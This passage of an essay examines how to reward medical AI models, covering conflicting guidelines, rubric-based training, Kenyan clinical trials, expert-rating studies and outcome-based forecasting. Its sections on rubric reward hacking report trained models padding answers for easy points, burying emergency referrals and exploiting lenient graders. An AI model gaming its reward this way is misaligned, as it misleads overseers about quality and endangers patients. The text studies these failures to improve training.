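A developer who tracks editions will know when a guideline has changed, but tracking does not make the panel change it sooner. Kaul and Khurshid note that guidelines typically take years to write. They describe a case in which OpenEvidence planned a Mayo Clinic patient's treatment by following 2018 guidelines, which focus on a widely available measurement, and ignored more precise laboratory results. A developer could give a criterion an expiry date, after which it counts for less until someone checks it against newer trials.

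When an official document does not mention a treatment, a model may treat the omission as evidence that the treatment fails. Kaul and Khurshid tested this with a published case of a woman whose repeated pancreatitis stopped after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, for a use its label does not cover. They asked Google's Gemini to check possible answers against the label, and it accepted "ineffective" as correct. One recovery is weak evidence that the drug works, but the label gave no grounds for calling it ineffective. Off-label uses are also common, making up 30% to 80% of prescriptions in some fields.

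Guidelines can also be right in general and wrong for a particular patient. Another of Kaul and Khurshid's cases is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles who often missed her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took for it was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem, lowered the furosemide and simplified her drug regimen, and this worked. OpenEvidence produced a plan, labeled guideline-directed, that raised the furosemide and added more drugs. A rubric that rewarded each guideline step separately could easily have scored that plan higher. A single published success can't establish how often this happens, but it does show why a reward should allow for justified departures from a guideline.

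Evidence weights create a further problem for poorer health systems. Where researchers have run few trials, as with many neglected tropical diseases, most advice will have low certainty and earn few points. HealthBench already has few criteria on these diseases, and the weights would make those criteria count for less. Weighting criteria only against others for the same disease would avoid this. HealthBench also has gaps for richer countries outside the West. Zheng and colleagues note that it has no coverage specific to Chinese guidelines.

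### When official guidelines conflict

Tying a reward to "the guideline" assumes that a single guideline exists. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a set of criteria designed for use as a reward, includes one that requires answers to follow "the latest clinical guidelines", without specifying whose. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) generates criteria from documents by named organizations, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE, and treats them as ground truth.

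Childhood vaccine guidance shows what can go wrong. Before 2025, a committee of outside experts spent one to two years reviewing evidence from many sources before advising the CDC on each new vaccine, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*. Important parts of that process have since changed. The American Academy of Pediatrics now approves a schedule that, according to *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), is based on continuing review of the latest data. By August 2026, American parents faced conflicting guidance, and Parker (2026) offered help navigating it in *WashU Expert*.

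Suppose one schedule recommends a vaccine for every infant and another recommends it only for those at high risk. Only a reward tied to the first would favour telling all parents to vaccinate. If a developer's criteria follow the CDC automatically, a change in federal policy could reverse the training signal without any new study. Averaging the two schedules would make the signal less clear, and choosing whichever is newer would favour the body that publishes most often.

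The developer could instead trace both recommendations to the evidence. If the panels disagree about how well the vaccine works or how often it causes harm, an answer that uses the better-supported estimate should get the higher reward. But the panels might agree on those facts and disagree about how large a benefit justifies vaccinating everyone. No trial can settle that, so the reward should favour an answer that tells parents about the disagreement and gives them the agreed risks and benefits.

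In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies. To turn that principle into a reward, a developer still has to choose who grades the evidence when the official bodies disagree.

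## Do higher scores from experts mean better results?

Even a rubric built on good evidence helps patients only if experts would judge the higher-scoring answers better as a whole, and if the answers experts judge better leave patients healthier. In 2026 several groups examined the first condition by training models on medical rubrics, and a trial in Kenya tested the second. Researchers in psychotherapy and teaching have studied for much longer whether work that experts rate higher leads to better results.

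### Higher scores, worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a small Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric, with another language model as the grader. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

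Without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training changed the average scores as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become almost three times as long. They covered more topics, but they also contained more false claims.

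The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their points were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only about 9% depended on whether a claim was true or on leaving something out. Language models wrote these rubrics, but HealthBench's physicians also favoured content that should be present, by 76% to 23%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead or distract.

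No doctors took part in the comparison, so it shows how AI judges rated the answers. The judges also had instructions to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Few doctors would object to that rule, but it may have strengthened the judges' preference for the untrained model.

A model can also gain points from the grader's mistakes. In another run, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did the grading, and the researchers examined the criteria it newly marked as met. All three judges rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The grader often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for the right topic when the criterion required a specific claim. With a stronger grader, the judges rejected only 15% to 21%. But the model that lost on 78.4% of questions had trained with the stronger grader, because accurate grading can't fix a rubric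 that gives points for the wrong things.

### How extra advice makes up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined the cause more closely, again with a small Qwen model and medical rubrics. It measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so the model improved on one expert standard but got worse on another.

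In one test, a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required that the answer not bury its referral in a long text.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the score changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. Rephrasing an answer moved the score by about 1 point, so the last two effects were too small to distinguish from a change in wording.

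When a rubric adds up points, an answer can leave out the most important advice and still score as well as one that includes it. For example, a rubric for answers about a feverish baby might give 10 points for telling the parents to get urgent care, 2 for explaining why, and 2 for each of five general tips, such as offering fluids. An answer with only the urgent advice and the explanation would earn 12 of the 22 points, and so would an answer with everything except the urgent advice. The tips are easier to learn because the model can add them to almost any answer, whereas it has to work out which babies need urgent care.

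ProRubric, the proposed remedy, groups related criteria. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If urgent care and the explanation form one group and the tips form another, the first answer still earns 12 points but the second earns only 10. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

The table compares ProRubric with other ways of using the same medical rubrics.

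| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria combine helped a good deal, even with the same wording. But no version restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups of criteria, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

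A simpler method, training the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, did better on this measure, raising appropriateness to 66.3. It raised the HealthBench score about as much as ProRubric did, but lowered the score on a medical exam by almost six points. The fall in appropriateness therefore came from how the reward used the rubrics, not from the training questions.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried another remedy, ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on the same easy points. Without this change, the score a stronger judge gave the model on HealthBench's Hard conversations peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The gain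 was larger for science questions, from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the scores still fell after their peak.

Experts don't always judge a model's answers to be worse after it has been trained on a rubric. Clinicians usually preferred the ResidencyRL system to its untrained version, though nobody has tested which features of its training mattered.

AI judges also miss some errors, and a developer could mistake the resulting high scores for good results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI judges could barely tell a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. In another test, AI judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts and passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Training a model on such a judge's scores may make the errors the judge overlooks more common.

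Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to compare each new system with the one it would replace, on cases that developers have never used and without knowing which system wrote which answer. This would test the link between the score and experts' overall judgment, but not the link to health. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that neither of the two rubric studies in which quality fell measured harm to patients.

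### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during a visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark comes with a warning the officer must read before going on, but the officer makes every decision.

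*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access to it. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse the results.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated each diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

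Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. Chance could easily explain this difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

These figures also imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only about one patient in 25 still felt unwell a week later. So most of what the physicians called errors did not stop patients from recovering. Some may have caused harm that takes longer to appear, such as antibiotic resistance, and others may have had no effect on health.

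The ratings also had weaknesses. When two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only moderately better than chance. They also saw only the written record, and by the end of the study the AI group's notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better, so the tool may have improved the records more than the decisions.

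Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest the larger drop may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A language model had advised the officers on their notes, so another language model might rate the resulting notes more highly. The same problem could affect a reward model that grades answers from a related system.

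Patients' choices about where to seek care could also be misleading. Among patients who received medicines that a physician judged inappropriate, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier when they got the medicine they wanted. A developer who treated patients staying with Penda as a sign of success could have rewarded unnecessary prescriptions.

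### The trial that followed patients

A second study mainly examined patients' results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Experts again preferred the care that officers gave with the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. They did not know whether the officer had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the AI group, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans (1.25 to 2.34).

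The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or another higher-level facility, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

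The two results seem to contradict each other, because the AI group had slightly more failures but an odds ratio below 1. The most likely reason is that the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw an officer without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the tool was used most, the simple totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

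A made-up example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 27 of 900 fail (3.0%) | 12 of 300 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic 2 | 3 of 300 fail (1.0%) | 12 of 900 fail (1.3%) |
| Total | 30 of 1,200 fail (2.5%) | 24 of 1,200 fail (2.0%) |

The AI group does better at both clinics but worse in total. An adjusted analysis is the better guide here because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic. But the apparent benefit in the Penda trial depends on that adjustment. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted estimate, a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The unadjusted number of failures was not lower.

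### What the trial leaves open

The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly be between 13 fewer failures and one more. Preventing five would be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents per patient, but the trial did not establish whether the tool helps patients.

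Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The first Penda study gave little reason to expect so large an effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and all such errors were equally dangerous, a 13% drop in errors would reduce failures by 13%, from 2.0% of patients to about 1.7%, for an odds ratio of about 0.87. That ratio is well inside the trial's interval, and so is 1, which would mean no effect. The trial would therefore probably have looked much the same whether the physicians' ratings were an excellent guide to patients' results or a useless one. A co-author told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

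The type of patient also matters. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. In those cases, even a clearly better decision may make little measurable difference.

Two weeks is also too short to see some of the most valuable benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If the treatment prevents heart failure a year later, a 14-day trial would not record the benefit. The same is true of treating high blood pressure, which prevents strokes over many years.

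The trial's outcome also depended partly on expert opinion. Two of the six family physicians reviewed each possible failure and decided whether it met the definition and was related to the original visit. They did not know which group the patient was in, so they could not deliberately favour one side. But whether a diagnosis was "missed" or a prescription was "inappropriate" is a professional judgment. If the physicians shared a mistaken belief about a treatment, it could affect both their ratings of the care and their count of failures.

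Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on such judgments, though doctors still decide whom to admit. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were admitted or died. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so we can infer almost nothing about the tool's effect from these events.

More specific measures of care did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment (which could mean no antibiotics). Officers with the tool diagnosed new high blood pressure cases in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Both differences could be due to chance. But if the tool improved treatment plans as much as the ratings suggest, we might have expected some improvement in these common decisions.

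Officers also did not always act on the tool's advice. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. In the first study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how their response to warnings compared with their colleagues', but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Good advice can therefore fail to improve results when people don't fully follow it, and a reward based on patients' results would still penalise the advice.

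The trial shows why expert ratings appeal to developers. Physicians' ratings of 2,000 visits clearly favoured the AI tool, while outcomes from more than 9,000 patients did not settle whether it helped or harmed. A reward model trained on ratings would learn much faster, but it would learn the right thing only if the ratings reflect what makes patients better.

### Therapists' ratings and patients' recovery

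Psychotherapy researchers have compared ratings of therapists with patients' recovery many times. Trained raters typically listen to recorded sessions and score the therapist's adherence and competence. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, define adherence as how accurately a therapist carries out the parts of a treatment, and competence as how skilfully.

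Ratings of therapists' adherence and competence don't predict patients' recovery well. In 2010 Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber combined 36 studies and found that patients' improvement had an average correlation of 0.02 with adherence and 0.07 with competence, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

Later studies have mostly found the same. Collyer and colleagues found a link between adherence and results in therapy for children and adolescents, but the link explains less than 1% of the variation in outcomes, according to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found that competence ratings did not help predict outcomes for patients with depression or anxiety, and that adherence had negligible effects.

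Ratings may still identify unusually good and bad therapists, even if they can't rank the rest. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* describes a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence was not consistently related to results, but patients of the most competent tenth of therapists did best and those of the least competent tenth did worst. Competence may also matter more for some conditions. According to the published protocol for the D*Phase-study, a trial of depression treatments, an earlier meta-analysis found a modest effect of competence in studies of depression.

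Weak correlations don't prove that skill is unimportant. Many things besides their therapist affect whether patients recover. In the study of routine psychiatric care, differences between therapists accounted for about 9% of the variation in patients' disability scores. If that estimate is right, even a perfect measure of a therapist's lasting skill could have a correlation of at most √0.09, or 0.3, with those scores.

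Inconsistent ratings weaken the correlation further. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes),

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.3, the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.8, researchers will see a correlation of only about 0.19.

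Patients also affect how their therapists perform. A therapist may look less skilful with someone who is very ill or hostile, which would make skill seem more helpful than it is. A therapist might follow the manual more closely when a patient is not improving, which would make adherence seem less helpful than it is. Simple correlations can't separate these influences from the effect of the therapy.

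Most of these studies also involve qualified therapists, often trained and supervised in the treatment. A chatbot's worst replies could be much worse than anything these therapists would say, and expert ratings might be very good at catching them. The evidence gives less reason to expect that raising an already competent chatbot's rating would help more of its users recover.

### Classroom observation and pupils' learning

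Schools have a similar problem, but they can measure learning every year. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, began studying about 3,000 American teachers in 2009. Trained observers scored videos of lessons using several published rubrics. Researchers then compared the scores with how much each teacher's pupils improved on tests, after allowing for the pupils' earlier results.

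Teachers with higher observation scores tended to have pupils who learned more, but the correlations were modest, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3. This was partly because one observer's score for one lesson was a poor measure of a teacher. Well under half of the variation in such scores reflected lasting differences between teachers, and the rest came from the particular lesson, class or observer. Averaging scores across several lessons and observers made them more reliable.

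Averaging can't remove every bias. Matthew Steinberg and Rachel Garrett analysed the project's data and found that teachers received higher observation scores when their pupils had started the year with better test results. A lesson may look better when the class already understands the material. A reward based on how good a tutoring session looks could likewise favour a system because its pupils are more able.

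The project dealt with part of this problem by randomly assigning classes to teachers within the same school and grade. Researchers had already predicted each teacher's effectiveness from earlier test gains, classroom observations and pupil surveys. On average, pupils assigned to teachers predicted to be more effective learned more, by about as much as predicted. This is good evidence for the combined measure, but it doesn't show that observation alone would have worked.

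When the researchers chose the weights that best predicted gains on state tests, they gave observation less than a tenth of the total and earlier test gains most of it. That partly reflects what they were trying to predict, since a teacher who has raised scores on a test before is likely to do so again. Parents also want schools to teach things that state tests don't measure. And an observer can tell a teacher which part of a lesson went wrong, which an end-of-year test result can't show.

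## What can a model learn from outcomes that experts would not teach it?

If expert ratings are only a weak guide to results, a developer could train a model on the results instead. Suppose a model learns to estimate knee pain from X-rays. If it learns from doctors' judgments, it will also learn any error they share. With enough examples of the pain that patients report, it will instead learn to predict the average pain for each kind of X-ray.

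Suppose patients whose knee X-rays show a certain feature have an average pain of 60 on a 100-point scale, but doctors overlook the feature and rate their pain at 40. Training a model on more of the doctors' ratings will only bring its prediction closer to 40. Patients' own reports vary much more than the doctors' ratings, perhaps with a standard deviation of 20, but the average of 100 reports is typically off by 2 points and the average of 10,000 by 0.2.

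That much is arithmetic. Whether outcomes really teach a model something new depends on four empirical premises:

- Experts share some errors.
- The model's data contain signs of the outcome that experts miss or misjudge.
- The recorded outcome measures what matters to people and is not just another expert decision.
- There are enough cases to find those signs among the noise.

Medical reversals support the first premise for treatments, but a developer has to check all four premises for each new task. Two studies that predate today's chatbots show how to do this.

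### Pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis, the wearing down of the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British patients. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, which led some researchers to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested whether the grade missed causes of pain inside the knee.

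The team trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%.

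| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain among patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

The team trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features as well as pain, to steer it towards medically meaningful features. But those 19 features accounted for only 73% of the variation in its pain scores, and the scores were just as strongly related to pain after the team controlled for them. So the network was using something that radiologists do not routinely record.

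The racial mix of the training data also mattered. When the team removed all Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Nobody knows exactly what the network detected. Team member Jure Leskovec told Stanford HAI that the pain is "in the knee, not somewhere else", but later work gives reason for caution. Dartmouth Health describes a study that used X-rays from the same project to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Given one person who avoided beer and one who didn't, that study's network gave the abstainer the higher score 73% of the time. A knee X-ray doesn't show what someone drinks, so the network must have relied on shortcuts, which are details that happen to correlate with the answer. Koback, Hill and colleagues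 (2024) found that patients' outcomes differed between the clinical centres that took the X-rays, so a network might predict outcomes partly by recognising the centre.

The knee-pain team had tested for that shortcut. They trained the network on four of the five centres and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each centre. On average, the network still explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The team also published a heatmap that suggested the network relied mainly on the joint, but this is weaker evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) points out that the refried-bean network also had heatmaps, which were spurious. The pain network probably did detect real signs of pain in the knee, though shortcuts may have contributed.

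The team suggested that its score could give more people access to knee replacement, which is a different operation from trimming a meniscus. If surgeons judged severity by the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%.

But the network learned to predict who was in pain, not who would feel better after surgery. One patient's X-ray might show damage that a new joint would remove, while another's might show a condition that would still hurt afterwards. The network could predict the same pain for both, although only the first would benefit. The team called this part of its analysis speculative and noted that no trial had shown that the benefit of joint replacement depends on how the X-ray looks.

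### Heart attacks that doctors do not test for

Two members of the knee team also studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) analysed 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, in 3% of visits. An algorithm learned to predict from information available when patients arrived which tests would lead to treatment for a blocked artery.

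Doctors tested many people who had little to gain. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% among the tenth with the highest. Sixty-two percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value, although testing looked worthwhile on average, at about $90,000.

Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. They tested only 38% of patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the riskiest fifth of tested patients. This alone doesn't show that the doctors were wrong, because they could see things missing from the algorithm's data. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), for example, record the heart's electrical activity. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs to the data, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients who had one.

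Nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted heart attacks diagnosed late, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths. These events followed 1.1% of untested visits overall, but 15.6% of those in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%. The rate exceeded 2% in the four highest-risk groups, which together made up 6.9% of untested patients, though the top two made up less than 1%.

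In at least some cases, doctors seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than recognising it and thinking the patient too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at patients who had not had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the riskiest of these patients, 4.3% had an event within 30 days.

The most direct evidence came from comparing shifts, because some tested more patients than others and patients don't choose when to arrive on that basis. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average, but the high-risk patients among them were less likely to die. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the shifts that tested most would lower their death rate over the next year from 7.7% to 5.2%. This estimate assumes that the shift affected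 patients' health only through testing. It also applies only to patients whose chance of a test depended on the shift, so it excludes those whom no shift would have tested.

A model trained to imitate these doctors would have learned their mistakes. The simple formula that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. A panel could correct a rubric that relied too heavily on chest pain, but it would struggle to list 224 mostly weak signs and give each the right weight.

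Mullainathan and Obermeyer found similar patterns in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. They could not repeat the most direct test because those records did not show shifts. More recently, *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* examined Medicare patients admitted to hospital with ten dangerous conditions. It estimated that in 3.2% of cases doctors may have missed the diagnosis in the nine days before admission, and these patients were more likely to die within 30 days. This supports the concern about missed emergencies, but the study did not test whether an algorithm would have caught them.

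### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train language models on outcomes by asking them to forecast events and scoring the forecasts once the results are known. They need to use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true estimate.

The Brier score, which researchers used for the oncologists' forecasts, is proper. For one forecast it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of needing a ventilator. The table shows the average penalty for different forecasts under the Brier score and under a rule that seems equally reasonable, the absolute difference between p and y.

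| Forecast | Average Brier penalty | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Brier score favours the honest answer, 30%. The plain gap favours 0%, so it would train a model to sound certain. If the true chance is q, the average Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q.

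The log score, another proper rule, gives log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 1% for an event that happens scores −4.6, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.7.

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that always forecasting the average rate can score well when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 5% of events happen, a model that always answers 5% has a Brier score of about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual cases.

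### Training on news and markets

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small DeepSeek model on resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and on 100,000 machine-written questions. The reward was the negative Brier score. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions and measured calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

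| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the model more accurate than the much larger o1, but still much less accurate than the betting market. The model's bets still earned more than 10% in a simulation, so its forecasts may have contained some information that the market prices lacked.

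The training method could undo the benefit of a proper score. When GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, it shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes. With this step, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and some were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 8% were in those two tenths.

In a later paper, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train a Qwen model on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247, about what it would get by always answering 50%, to 0.179. A Qwen model seven times as large scored 0.211. *Future-as-Label* argues that an AI judge only reinterprets information the forecaster already had, whereas an outcome adds new information. A doctor who grades an answer before the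 patient's outcome is known also only reinterprets existing information.

Other groups have found similar gains:

- Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised an open OpenAI model from 38.6 to 45.8 points, slightly above the leading general models it was compared with. Always answering 50% earns 0 points, and perfect foresight earns 100.
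- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used questions that require a written answer as well as a probability. The Brier score alone gave the model little reason to guess when it was unsure, and adding a point for a correct answer made it more accurate.
- *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. It stores their forecasts, fills in the rewards when the results arrive and then updates the models. Three models improved over successive rounds.

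AI forecasters may now be as good as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The top system searches for news and combines several models, and the institute does not attribute the system's success to training on outcomes.

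Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for its market questions. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. Training on outcomes has made weaker models much better forecasters, but there is less evidence that it teaches them things the best human forecasters don't know.

### Predicting events from hospital notes

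In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) applied the method to intensive-care records. They split each patient's notes at a random moment. A language model wrote questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or die before leaving hospital, and answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions from 702 hospital stays without any work by doctors.

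Training an open OpenAI model on 6,400 of the questions, with the log score as the reward, lowered its Brier score on 500 held-out questions from 0.199 to 0.145. Before this training, the model did no better than always forecasting the average rate of 25%. Its calibration error also fell, from 0.127 to 0.040. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.146 without special training. The difference between the trained model and GPT-5 is too small to mean much, especially since the test questions came from only about 50 hospital stays.

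Many of the questions asked about outcomes that were also doctors' decisions, such as whether a patient would receive a transfusion, a breathing tube or a drug to raise blood pressure. If doctors give too many transfusions, an accurate model will predict the unnecessary ones too. Forecasts of deaths are less affected by this problem, so the case for training on outcomes is stronger for them. Turtel and colleagues report only overall scores for the 500 questions, so it is hard to tell how much the model learned about patients' health and how much about doctors' habits.

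### From a forecast to a decision

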